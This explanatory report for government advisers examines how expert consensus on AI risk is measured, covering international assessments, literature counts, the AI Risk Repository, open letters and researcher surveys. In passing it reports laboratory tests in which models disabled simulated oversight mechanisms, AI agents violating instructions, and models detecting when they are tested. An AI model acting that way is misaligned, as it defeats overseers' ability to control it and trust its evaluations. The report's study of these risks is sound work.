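# Recording and Updating Expert Consensus on AI Risk for Government Advisers

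## What expert consensus means and why governments ask for it

Expert consensus on AI risk is the level of agreement among a defined group of specialists on a stated claim about the harm AI may cause, as shown by a stated method. Most such claims concern general-purpose AI, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Researchers look for agreement by counting positions in the literature, questioning specialists, or bringing them together to write a joint assessment. Since 2023, governments have set up two international expert bodies to write such assessments.

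A minister may ask an adviser what specialists think about loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full assessment from a group of 96 experts, reported broad consensus that the general-purpose AI of the time lacked the capabilities to pose this risk. Opinion varied greatly on how likely loss of control was within the next several years. Some experts considered it implausible, some considered it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

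An adviser who answers "experts disagree" leaves out what experts agree on about existing systems, and the minister may conclude that nobody knows anything. "Experts warn" is just as unhelpful, because an expert can be found to warn about almost anything, and the phrase leaves out the specialists who find the scenario implausible. A usable answer states the claim, the group of experts it is attributed to, the date, and the point on which specialists disagree.

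The date of a consensus statement matters a good deal. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, based on evidence published before December 2025, but they also described laboratory tests in which models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 members, had written that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems were lacking and that cases of AI agents violating their instructions were accumulating. These statements are compatible, but an adviser who repeated only the sentence from January 2025 would still mislead a minister in late 2026.

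Disagreement among experts is useful too, once somebody explains what it is about. Bengio and colleagues attributed economists' disagreement about AI's effect on employment partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually perform nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. A minister can ask officials to watch for signs of either development.

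### The terms

In this report, an expert is someone whose research, training or practice gives them knowledge of the particular claim being assessed. Expertise in one part of AI does not carry over to all of it. For example, a machine-learning researcher may know what the next generation of models will probably do but have no special insight into their effect on wages.

Whoever convenes a group decides who counts as an expert. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) called for a UN panel with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, geographical and gender balance, and no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Governments and international organisations nominated an advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report, and the 2025 list includes university professors,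 a US Department of Commerce official and an employee of Sony Group. Members of one group may not share a view that the other group agrees on.

Consensus is a matter of degree, so the definition includes a level of agreement and a stated method. The UN panel described its July 2026 text as representing "a broad consensus among its members". Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, complained that the panel had stated no threshold for the phrase. Their complaint is fair because a reader cannot tell whether 39 of the 40 members accepted a given finding or 25 did.

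The spread of published views is the range and frequency of positions in papers, reports, letters and interviews, whoever wrote them. Because people with strong opinions write more, this spread can be wide while most specialists agree, or narrow while they are split. Expert elicitation means asking specialists for judgements, often probabilities, by a fixed procedure. In an assessment report, appointed experts judge a body of evidence for policymakers without recommending policies. The General Assembly calls this approach "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

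### Agreement among people and convergence of evidence

"Scientific consensus" can mean that people hold the same view, or that separate research methods keep giving the same result. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University brief, treats agreement as the endpoint of replication, converging methods and work across disciplines. Its first example is evolution, where genetics, fossils, anatomy and molecular biology all came to support one account. Its second is genetically modified crops, which were the subject of intense public controversy for years while decades of toxicology, epidemiology and agricultural science supported the conclusion that approved varieties carried no greater health risk than conventional crops.

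AI has not reached that stage. Velasco and colleagues observe that there is still no scientific consensus on what AI is and what impact it can have. They use a scheme from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which a field begins with many competing theories and no agreed ground rules. Specialists in a field this young may agree before the research has converged. Their agreement then rests on theory, early experiments and professional judgement, and advisers should say so.

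Such agreement can still count as evidence, provided that the people formed their judgments with some independence from one another. Suppose each specialist endorses a claim 70% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. One endorsement multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Five independent endorsements multiply them by (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69, so an observer who started at even odds becomes almost 99% confident that the claim is true. If four of the five adopted the first one's view, the multiplier remains about 2.3 and the observer becomes only 70% confident.

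Real groups fall somewhere between these cases. When *n* equally reliable people estimate a quantity and the errors of any two of them have correlation *ρ*, their average is about as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent people. With an illustrative correlation of 0.3, a group of 40 is equivalent to roughly three independent people, and so is a group of 80. Recruiting people who rely on different evidence or come from different schools of thought improves accuracy more than adding people similar to those already in the group.

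Specialists are independent in this sense if each would have answered differently had the evidence looked different to them. They can still read each other's papers. A shared employer, a drafting meeting in which junior members defer to senior ones, or reliance on the same test results can weaken this independence. Tucker and colleagues raised the last of these against the UN panel, which had criticised the practice of AI companies evaluating their own systems and then relied on evidence from those companies and organisations close to them. They also asked for itemised declarations of members' interests and a clearer account of the panel's independence from states. They said they had no evidence of capture, so their complaint concerns what outsiders can verify.

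Advisers can easily overlook another kind of dependence, the overlap between expert groups. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least four other members of the UN panel (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to the 2025 safety report, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition repeatedly. The pool of experts is small, so some overlap is hard to avoid. The overlap does not make a shared finding wrong, but a finding that appears in both documents has much less support than two independent confirmations would give it.

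### The evidence dilemma

Governments ask for expert judgement on AI largely because they cannot wait for the research to converge. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI called the problem an evidence dilemma. Evidence lags behind the pace of AI development, so policymakers must either make consequential decisions now on insufficient scientific grounds or wait and perhaps lose the chance to intervene.

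The panel took the idea from the International AI Safety Report. Bengio had written there that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities jumped suddenly. Bengio and colleagues later added that governments acting too early may entrench an ineffective intervention.

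Part of the lag comes from how fast models improve. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the panel reported that the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. When models score almost perfectly on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell a very capable model from a better one. The rest of the lag comes from limited access and from the models themselves. Companies hold most of the information about their own systems, and government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. Reassuring results are also harder to trust because models may have memorised published answers, and some can detect when they are being tested.

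The first safety report ran into the problem before it was published in January 2025. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024. Before publication, OpenAI announced early results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, Bengio among them, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio added a chair's note telling readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the text was written.

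The UN panel called the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and pointed to harder and more realistic tests, methods for examining the inside of a model, and monitoring after release. That is rather hopeful given the problems the panel itself described with these remedies. Few organisations have invested enough in the new tests, outside evaluators need deeper access to closed models, and no common standard exists for analysing how people use AI systems without compromising their privacy. Bengio described a different partial answer, in which rules either set out in advance the safeguards that new evidence of a risk will trigger or require a developer to provide evidence of safety before release.

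Tucker and colleagues worry more about governments acting hastily. They think the UN panel dwelt on how inadequate governance is for the most advanced models, undervalued existing laws, and so risked encouraging discretionary interventions. They cite a US export-control directive of June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days before the government reversed it. Expert consensus cannot settle how a government should weigh that kind of disruption against the harm of delay. But specialists can tell a minister how likely they think a harm is and what would change their minds, which is often the best evidence available when the government has to decide.

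Governments also have a more practical need for expert consensus. According to the UN panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable models. Announcing the panel's findings, the United Nations (2026) said governments were making consequential decisions using sources that change rapidly and often conflict. A joint assessment gives a small ministry access to expert judgement it could not assemble domestically.

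### From the radiation committee to the UN panel

Governments were asking for expert consensus long before the concern about AI. In 1955 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee on the effects of atomic radiation. The committee evaluates the sources and effects of radiation and leaves other bodies to set standards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change followed in 1988. It has a broader subject, and governments approve its summaries line by line.

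Velasco and colleagues argue that separating assessment from regulation has protected the credibility of such bodies. Their evidence is a set of case histories, and their lead author works in the UN office that houses the AI panel's secretariat, but they do include a failure. Over 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, and the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the result, even though the experts had agreed on it.

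In November 2023, governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific report on AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out in May 2024 and involved experts nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The first full International AI Safety Report followed in January 2025.

UN member states promised their own panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years, disclose conflicts of interest and produce an annual summary report. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

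The second International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It plans its first comprehensive report for 2027.

### Routes to a consensus statement

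An adviser will meet expert opinion on AI in five main forms, and what each can support depends on how it was produced. The chronology above includes a public timetable only for the written assessments. The duration of the other forms varies with the size of the exercise, so the table lists what determines it.

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature count | Published papers, which researchers sort by the position each one takes | The share of papers for and against a claim, which measures the spread of published views | Depends on how many papers the researchers must read and classify; the views are as old as the papers |
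| Survey | One set of questions to a sample of specialists | The distribution of individual answers | One round of answers, then analysis |
| Delphi study | Anonymous answers over several rounds; participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own | Final ratings, with the differences that remain | At least two rounds, with time between them to compile the answers |
| Forecasting panel | Questions about datable events, put to specialists or to generalists with accurate records | Individual and combined probabilities | One or more rounds; nobody can check accuracy until the dates in the questions arrive |
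| Written assessment | Published research, the judgement of appointed experts and comments from reviewers | An assessment report that describes agreement and disagreement in words | From the Bletchley summit, about 6 months to the interim report and 14 to the full one; about 10 months from the UN resolution to the preliminary report |

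## Why published views do not show what experts agree on

The easiest way to look for agreement among experts is to count the views they have already published. Researchers don't need a panel or a questionnaire, and anyone who doubts the result can repeat the count. In climate science, this method produced the 97% agreement figure, probably the best-known consensus statistic in any field. An adviser offered a similar figure for AI risk should be wary of it, because most of the conditions that made the climate count informative are missing.

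### How researchers counted agreement on climate change

In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes examined 928 papers on global climate change from 1993 to 2003 to see whether they accepted that human activity was warming the planet. None rejected it, according to *24 errors*, a later defence of such counts. Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming* gives her result as 75% of studies in support. Both figures are right, because the remaining quarter of the papers dealt with matters such as methods or ancient climates and took no position. Agreement is 75% among all the papers and 100% among those that took a position.

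Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2013) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the topics "global climate change" or "global warming". Volunteers sorted the abstracts by their position on human-caused warming, with the following result.

| Position in the abstract | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts |
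|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% |
| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% |
| Uncertain about the cause | 40 | 0.3% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% |

The headline figure is the number of endorsing papers divided by the number of papers that take a position:

3,896 / (3,896 + 78 + 40) = 3,896 / 4,014 = 97.1%

Cook and colleagues left two thirds of the abstracts out of the denominator. Including them would have lowered the result to 32.6%.

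Which denominator is better depends on why the other papers took no position. A chemist writing about ice cores has little reason to restate the cause of modern warming. If papers took no position for reasons like this, the omission isn't evidence either way, and it is sensible to exclude them. But some authors may have taken no position because they doubted the claim. If a share *s* of the papers without a position came from authors who accept the claim, overall agreement would be (3,896 + 7,930*s*) / 11,944. That is 97% if these authors accept the claim at the same rate as those who took a position, 66% if half of them accept it, and 33% if none do. We can't tell from the abstracts alone which of these is true.

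Cook and colleagues therefore asked authors to rate their own papers. The share with no position fell to 35.5%, since authors knew the full text and the volunteers had seen only the title and abstract. Among the self-rated papers that took a position, 97.2% endorsed human-caused warming. Many papers had moved out of the no-position group, yet the share endorsing human-caused warming among the rest had barely changed. This is good evidence that little doubt had gone unstated, but it is not conclusive because only about one in seven of the invited authors replied.

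Critics mostly objected to the rating procedure. *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016) objects that Cook and colleagues did not test for systematic differences between raters, left many abstracts unaccounted for, and did not explain how they kept raters independent of one another or stopped early results from influencing later ratings. These complaints are reasonable. Two raters read each abstract, and they initially disagreed on about a third of the endorsement ratings, so the result depended a good deal on how they resolved their differences. Still, only a large error would have changed the conclusion. For the 97% figure to fall to 90%, about 280 of the endorsing abstracts would have to have rejected the claim or been uncertain about it, more than twice the number that the raters put in those two groups.

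The economist Richard Tol, a persistent critic of the study, did not dispute the conclusion either. *24 errors* quotes him as having "very little reason to doubt" that the consensus is correct. The reply also cites two earlier studies that reached 97% by other methods. Doran and Zimmermann (2009) surveyed Earth scientists and took the figure from a subgroup of only 77 who actively published climate research. Anderegg and colleagues analysed the public statements of publishing climate scientists. Analysing statements has the same weakness as counting papers, because scientists choose whether to make them. Despite its small subgroup, the survey is the most useful check of the three because the researchers asked people who might otherwise have said nothing.

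Cook wanted the figure for public communication. He told Scientific American that people who think scientists disagree may decide to wait until the scientists have worked it out. For that purpose, he only needed to show overwhelming agreement on one claim that scientists had studied for decades. An adviser on AI usually needs to know how far specialists agree on several unsettled claims, and a rough count is much less useful for that.

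### Why the method does not carry over to AI risk

Cook's raters looked for a single claim, about the cause of a change that scientists had already measured. AI risk is a collection of claims, most of them about the future. In January 2025, for example, experts agreed about the risk of losing control of existing AI systems but disagreed about the risk in the years ahead. A paper from that month warning about loss of control could have come from either side of that disagreement, so a rater who marked it as "endorsing the risk" would have recorded very little about the writer's view.

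Most AI papers also take no position on any such claim. Someone who improves a translation system or a method for compressing models has no reason to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Many climate papers took no position either, but they were at least about the climate. A count of AI papers would have to discard nearly all of them and rely on the small share about risk.

The people who write that part are not a random sample of specialists. Suppose that a share *p* of experts accept a claim, that every expert writes the same number of papers, and that those who accept the claim are *k* times as likely to publish their position as those who doubt it. The ratio that Cook used then comes out at

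*kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*)

If *k* is 1, the ratio equals *p* and the count is accurate. If experts are evenly split and *k* is 4, the ratio is 80%, and a field with no consensus appears to have one. The climate result holds even if this distortion is large. For an evenly split field to produce Cook's 97.1%, scientists who accepted human-caused warming would have had to be 33 times as likely to publish their view as those who did not, which is hard to believe.

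A *k* of 4 is plausible for AI risk. Researchers who consider human extinction from AI a serious possibility may spend their careers writing about it, while those who find the idea implausible usually work on something else and may mention it if an interviewer asks. The bias can also run the other way, because employees of AI companies may have worries that they cannot publish. They may also have reassuring evidence that their employer keeps confidential. A literature count therefore leaves out some of the best-informed people in the field. Nobody knows *k* for any of the main claims, and it probably differs between them.

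Finally, the level of "consensus" could depend on which publications researchers count and how they weight them. Cook and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers. Applied to AI risk, that rule would exclude much of the debate, which takes place in preprints, company reports, essays and online posts. Researchers who include these sources have to decide whether a blog post counts as much as a journal article, and whether ten posts by one author count ten times.

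### The AI Risk Repository

The AI Risk Repository, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, is the largest systematic collection of published views on AI risk. It is useful for its intended purpose of showing which risks people have written about, but readers can easily mistake it for a measure of what experts believe.

For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) look for documents that propose a classification of AI risks across several sectors, such as a government's list of risk categories or an academic taxonomy. They copy every category and subcategory of risk from each document in its original wording, then code each entry by cause and by kind of harm. The cause codes record whether a human or an AI system brings the harm about, whether it does so on purpose, and whether this happens before or after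 deployment. The harm codes cover seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. Each entry links to a quotation and a page number in the original document (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*), so an adviser can check what the authors meant.

The collection has grown quickly. In August 2024, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) listed 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. A spring 2025 revision listed 1,612 risks from 65. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the fourth version added nine frameworks in December 2025 and took the total past 1,700 risks. The 2026 paper gives 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

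The figure of 1,725 counts database entries, not distinct dangers, so its growth does not mean that AI became twice as dangerous in under two years. If twenty frameworks list privacy, the database has at least twenty privacy entries, and a framework that divides privacy into five subcategories adds several more. Some entries are not risks, and Slattery and colleagues discarded 87 of these when coding causes, including one that read only "governance - regulation".

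The share of documents that mention each subdomain is more informative. The 2025 revision by Slattery and colleagues gives these shares for the 65 documents it covered.

| Domain (share of documents) | Subdomains (share of documents) |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | Unfair discrimination 63%; toxic content 33%; unequal performance across groups 17% |
| Privacy and security (68%) | Loss of privacy 59%; security vulnerabilities of AI systems 37% |
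| Misinformation (46%) | False or misleading information 37%; loss of a shared reality 16% |
| Malicious actors and misuse (71%) | Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm 57%; disinformation, surveillance and influence 51%; fraud and manipulation 40% |
| Human-computer interaction (49%) | Loss of human agency 33%; overreliance and unsafe use 32% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (76%) | Power centralisation 41%; inequality and worse jobs 41%; environmental harm 38%; devaluation of human effort 35%; governance failure 30%; competitive dynamics 21% |
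| AI system safety, failures and limitations (75%) | Lack of capability or robustness 56%; AI pursuing its own goals 48%; lack of transparency 33%; dangerous capabilities 25%; multi-agent risks 5%; AI welfare and rights 3% |

On average, a document covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covered all of them. An official who bases a risk register on a single framework will therefore probably miss some risks, so checking the register against all 24 subdomains is worth an afternoon's work.

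The shares are a poor guide to expert opinion, largely because of how the team selected documents. They wanted broad classifications, so they excluded any document about only one category of risk. The team therefore did not count papers solely about AI and biological weapons, or solely about systems that pursue unintended goals, however many there were. They also excluded commentaries and editorials, where sceptics would be most likely to argue that a risk is overblown, since people who think a risk is negligible rarely write taxonomies. They left out documents in languages other than English because they lacked the resources to translate them.

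How the documents were found also matters. A single search of the research databases, in April 2024, found 21 of the 74 documents, and following citations led to another 13. The remaining 40 were suggested, mostly by people who had written existing frameworks, by other experts and through a public form on the website. Asking people in the field is a sensible way to find reports that databases miss, but it also means that more than half the collection reflects what a network of interested people knew about and thought worth adding.

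Of the 74 documents, 25 are peer-reviewed articles, 26 are preprints, 15 are reports and 8 are conference papers. A researcher who applied Cook's rule and kept only peer-reviewed work would lose 49 documents, or 41 if conference papers counted as peer-reviewed. The documents are also not independent. Several similar taxonomies come from one line of work by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, and each counts separately.

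### Mention and judged severity

Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or how severe the risks are. Saeri, Graham and colleagues have since asked specialists about both, using the same 24 subdomains, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The specialists rated the harm each risk would do by 2030 if organisations and governments added no further safeguards. The two rankings can be compared for four subdomains.

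| Subdomain | Share of documents that mention it | Rank by mentions (of 24) | Rank by severity (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 25% | 19 | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 20 | 2 |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 57% | 3 | 3 |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 32% | 17 | 20 |

The top three risks have the same mean severity to two decimal places, so their order means little. Experts put dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics at the top, but only about a quarter of the documents mention the first and about a fifth mention the second. More documents mention overreliance, which the experts placed near the bottom. The two rankings agree on weapons and cyberattacks, but an adviser who had only the document count could not have known that it was reliable there.

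Loss of a shared reality follows the same pattern. It appears in 16% of the documents, and only two other subdomains appear in fewer. But when Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, 21.6% included it. It tied with dangerous capabilities, and only three other risks were picked more often.

The mismatch has ordinary causes. Many frameworks cover a narrow subject. Of the 74 documents, 13 deal with large language models and 10 with generative AI, and a list of a chatbot's faults will include toxic output but not a race between states. Authors also borrow categories from earlier frameworks, so risks discussed in 2021 keep appearing while newer ones are slower to appear. Some risks are also split into more entries than others. Toxic content accounts for 8% of entries in the 2025 database, compared with 5% for weapons and cyberattacks, even though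 far fewer documents mention toxic content. Authors who discuss it tend to list hate speech, violence, sexual material and so on as separate entries.

Silence is especially hard to interpret for the rarest topics. Only two documents deal with AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could themselves have interests that deserve protection. Most of the other 72 probably omit it because they are about harm to people and the question never came up, so we cannot infer that experts consider it unimportant. The expert ratings do not help, because Saeri and colleagues used a severity scale for harm to humans and institutions, which their experts struggled to apply to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the low scores as a judgement that the issue does not matter.

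### Signed statements

Open letters seem to avoid some of these problems, because the signatories all endorse the same text and their names are public. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

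The statement made it hard to claim that only outsiders worried about extinction, which was useful and required only a few prominent signatories. It could not show what share of specialists agreed, because a list of signatures does not show what the rest of the field thinks. If 500 researchers from a field of 10,000 sign a letter, the share who agree with it could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The other 9,500 may disagree, or they may never have seen the letter. Some will share the concern but dislike the wording, some have employers who would object, and others sign nothing on principle.

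Even the lower limit is uncertain, because the count of signatories usually includes people who are not experts. Alongside researchers, the signatories of the 2023 statement included business executives and public figures with no research background in AI. An adviser who wants to use such a list as evidence about specialists has to decide which signatories qualify.

Short statements attract signatures partly because they leave things out. The one-sentence statement from 2023 gives no probability or date. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% this century could honestly sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 50% within a decade. Their signatures show that they agree on a priority, but they may disagree about nearly everything a minister would ask next.

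The number of signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, does not by itself show how widely specialists agree with it. To infer that, a reader must also know which specialists the organisers approached and how many of them declined. Comparing its signatures with those on an opposing letter would not help much, because the difference may only show which organisers contacted more people. An adviser can safely report that named specialists support a stated position, and should quote the position itself, because newspaper summaries tend to be stronger than the letters they describe.

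### What researchers think their colleagues believe

There is evidence from one part of AI that senior researchers can be badly wrong about what their field thinks, even though they go to the conferences, review the papers and talk informally with colleagues. A minister's office might reasonably call one to ask, but the answer may not correct for the problems with published views.

In May and June 2022, Julian Michael, Ari Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey, reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, whether they agreed with each of a series of controversial statements and how they thought the other respondents would answer. Comparing the average prediction with the actual answers shows how well a research community knows its own opinions. Of the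 480 respondents, 327 belonged to the survey's target group, people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. They made up around 5% of that group.

The most striking gap was over the statement that existing techniques, given the computing power and data that could become available this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree, but only 17% did. They also overestimated how much their colleagues believed in the usefulness of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. They underestimated how much their colleagues valued linguistic structure, building prior knowledge into models, and drawing on other disciplines.

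The most likely explanation is that researchers judged the field by its most visible work. By 2022, the papers that attracted attention came from groups training ever larger models and reporting better benchmark scores. Someone who inferred the field's opinion from those papers would have concluded that confidence in scaling was common. The survey cannot prove that respondents reasoned this way, but the pattern of their errors is consistent with it.

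Thirty-six percent of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Nobody could have learned this from their papers, most of which were about topics such as translation, parsing and question answering. A count of views in the literature would have listed those researchers as expressing no view, whether they agreed or disagreed.

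The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and opinions about what larger models can do have probably changed since. Because so few people in the field responded, the 17% figure may have been inaccurate even then. But the respondents were predicting one another's answers, so a skewed sample does not easily explain why they missed by 30 percentage points. An adviser who calls a prominent researcher should therefore ask what that researcher thinks and why, and treat any account of what "everyone in the field" believes as a guess that can be checked only by asking the others.

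## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach specialists who have never published a view on AI risk. How well the answers represent the field depends on whom the organisers invite, what exactly they ask and who replies.

Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. The newest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. About half of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. A minister may well hear that figure, and an adviser needs to know how the survey produced it to explain it.

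### Choosing whom to ask

Survey organisers first decide who counts as an expert, then build a sampling frame, the list of people from which they draw respondents. Nobody keeps a register of AI specialists, so organisers have to find them by something observable, such as their papers, their jobs or their willingness to volunteer.

Grace selects respondents by their publications. For the 2023 edition, her team wrote to every author they could contact from five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. An outsider could rebuild this list, and the organisers cannot quietly favour people who agree with them. But few people on it specialise in the effects of advanced AI. Asked how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, only 10.3% of respondents chose the top answer, "a great deal".

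A list of conference authors leaves out most lawyers, economists, security officials and governance specialists, because they publish elsewhere. It also leaves out many of the people who build the most capable systems. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the newest edition, notes that the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues, so the organisers think their staff are probably underrepresented. The list also contains errors. The organisers removed 472 of the 2,052 people who responded to the newest edition, mainly because they had been invited by mistake.

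Other researchers select people by professional role. For their ratings of AI risks, Saeri and colleagues accepted anyone with three substantive research contributions or at least two years in a relevant job, such as one at an AI laboratory, safety organisation, government AI agency or think tank. These criteria admit officials and company staff whom a conference list would miss. However, many such jobs exist because an employer already thinks AI is dangerous, so the criteria favour people who share that concern.

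Saeri and colleagues also let people nominate themselves through a public form. This can bring in knowledgeable people the organisers have never heard of, but it leaves out anyone who does not care enough to volunteer. It also makes a response rate impossible to calculate, because nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it. The team could track invitations only for people in their own database and colleagues nominated by participants. Of the 826 people in those two groups, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

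A self-selected group can give very different answers from a sample of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of an audience at Harvard University with those of the AI researchers Grace surveyed in 2023. Before the event, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, and the median answer fell in the 40–60% band. The researchers' mean was 16.2% and their median 5%. Part of the gap may come from slightly different wording, a different answer format and the two years between the surveys, and the audience were not chosen as experts. But people who attend an event about AI risk are also likely to be more worried about it than those who don't.

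### From invitation to answer

Once the organisers have a list, they try to get replies from people who do not care much about the subject. In 2023 Grace's invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". She announced the survey in advance, paid respondents $50 each and sent many reminders. Reminders raise the response rate. In 2022 the first round of invitations produced response rates of 8–9%, compared with the roughly 17% she gets after several reminders.

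Before sending out the questions, her team asked test respondents to think aloud while answering them, which reveals wording that people interpret differently than intended. The team also assigned most questions at random to between 5% and 50% of respondents. This kept the questionnaire to about 15 minutes and let the team compare answers to different wordings of the same question. It also meant that fewer people answered each of these questions, which critics have sometimes mistaken for respondents skipping them. Respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw.

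### The four editions

Survey respondents estimate when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They separately estimate when machines will be able to do every occupation. They are told to assume that science continues without major disruption and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. They also answer several differently worded questions about catastrophe.

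| Edition | Researchers invited | Responses | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Median chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 (21%) | 2061 | About 2136 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 5% ("extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2023 | Authors at six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 5% (extinction or disempowerment) |
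| December 2024 | Authors at six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first edition of the survey. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported the second, which covered replies received between 12 June and 3 August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the third. Between the second and third editions, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, the largest change in the series. Grace also expanded the survey from two venues to six for the third edition, so the two groups of respondents differed. The larger group gave similar answers on existential risk, but advisers should still be careful about attributing the whole 13-year shift to researchers changing their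 minds.

Respondents to the newest edition answered in December 2024, about 21 months before publication, so they had seen none of the systems released in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio presented the results in the context of the alarm that AI company insiders voiced in the autumn of 2026. The survey shows that similar worries existed well before then, but it can't show how worried researchers are now.

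Portfolio also reports where respondents agreed. About 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety, and 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread, for instance through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. A smaller share, 46%, had that level of concern about a powerful AI system with badly set goals. Respondents were divided on the best pace of development, with 34% preferring faster progress than at present, 29% the current pace and 34% slower progress. A government could cite the survey to support funding safety research, but not to support a slowdown.

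More recent polls are much smaller. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Nearly 40% thought developers should slow down work on the most advanced systems. Even if the 103 were a random sample, the margin of error would be nearly 10 percentage points either way, so this result is consistent with no change since 2024.

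### How wording changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The clearest example in the survey series is the gap between the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the newest edition it is 56 years later.

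The gap has narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and then 56, but it is still too large to ignore. According to Portfolio, the organisers do not know why it is so big, but they suspect that the different definitions and forms of question play a part. Perhaps people who think about an occupation picture a particular surgeon or judge and see obstacles that the abstract phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. An adviser who tells a minister that researchers expect human-level AI by 2042 is giving only one of the survey's two answers and leaving out the other, 2098.

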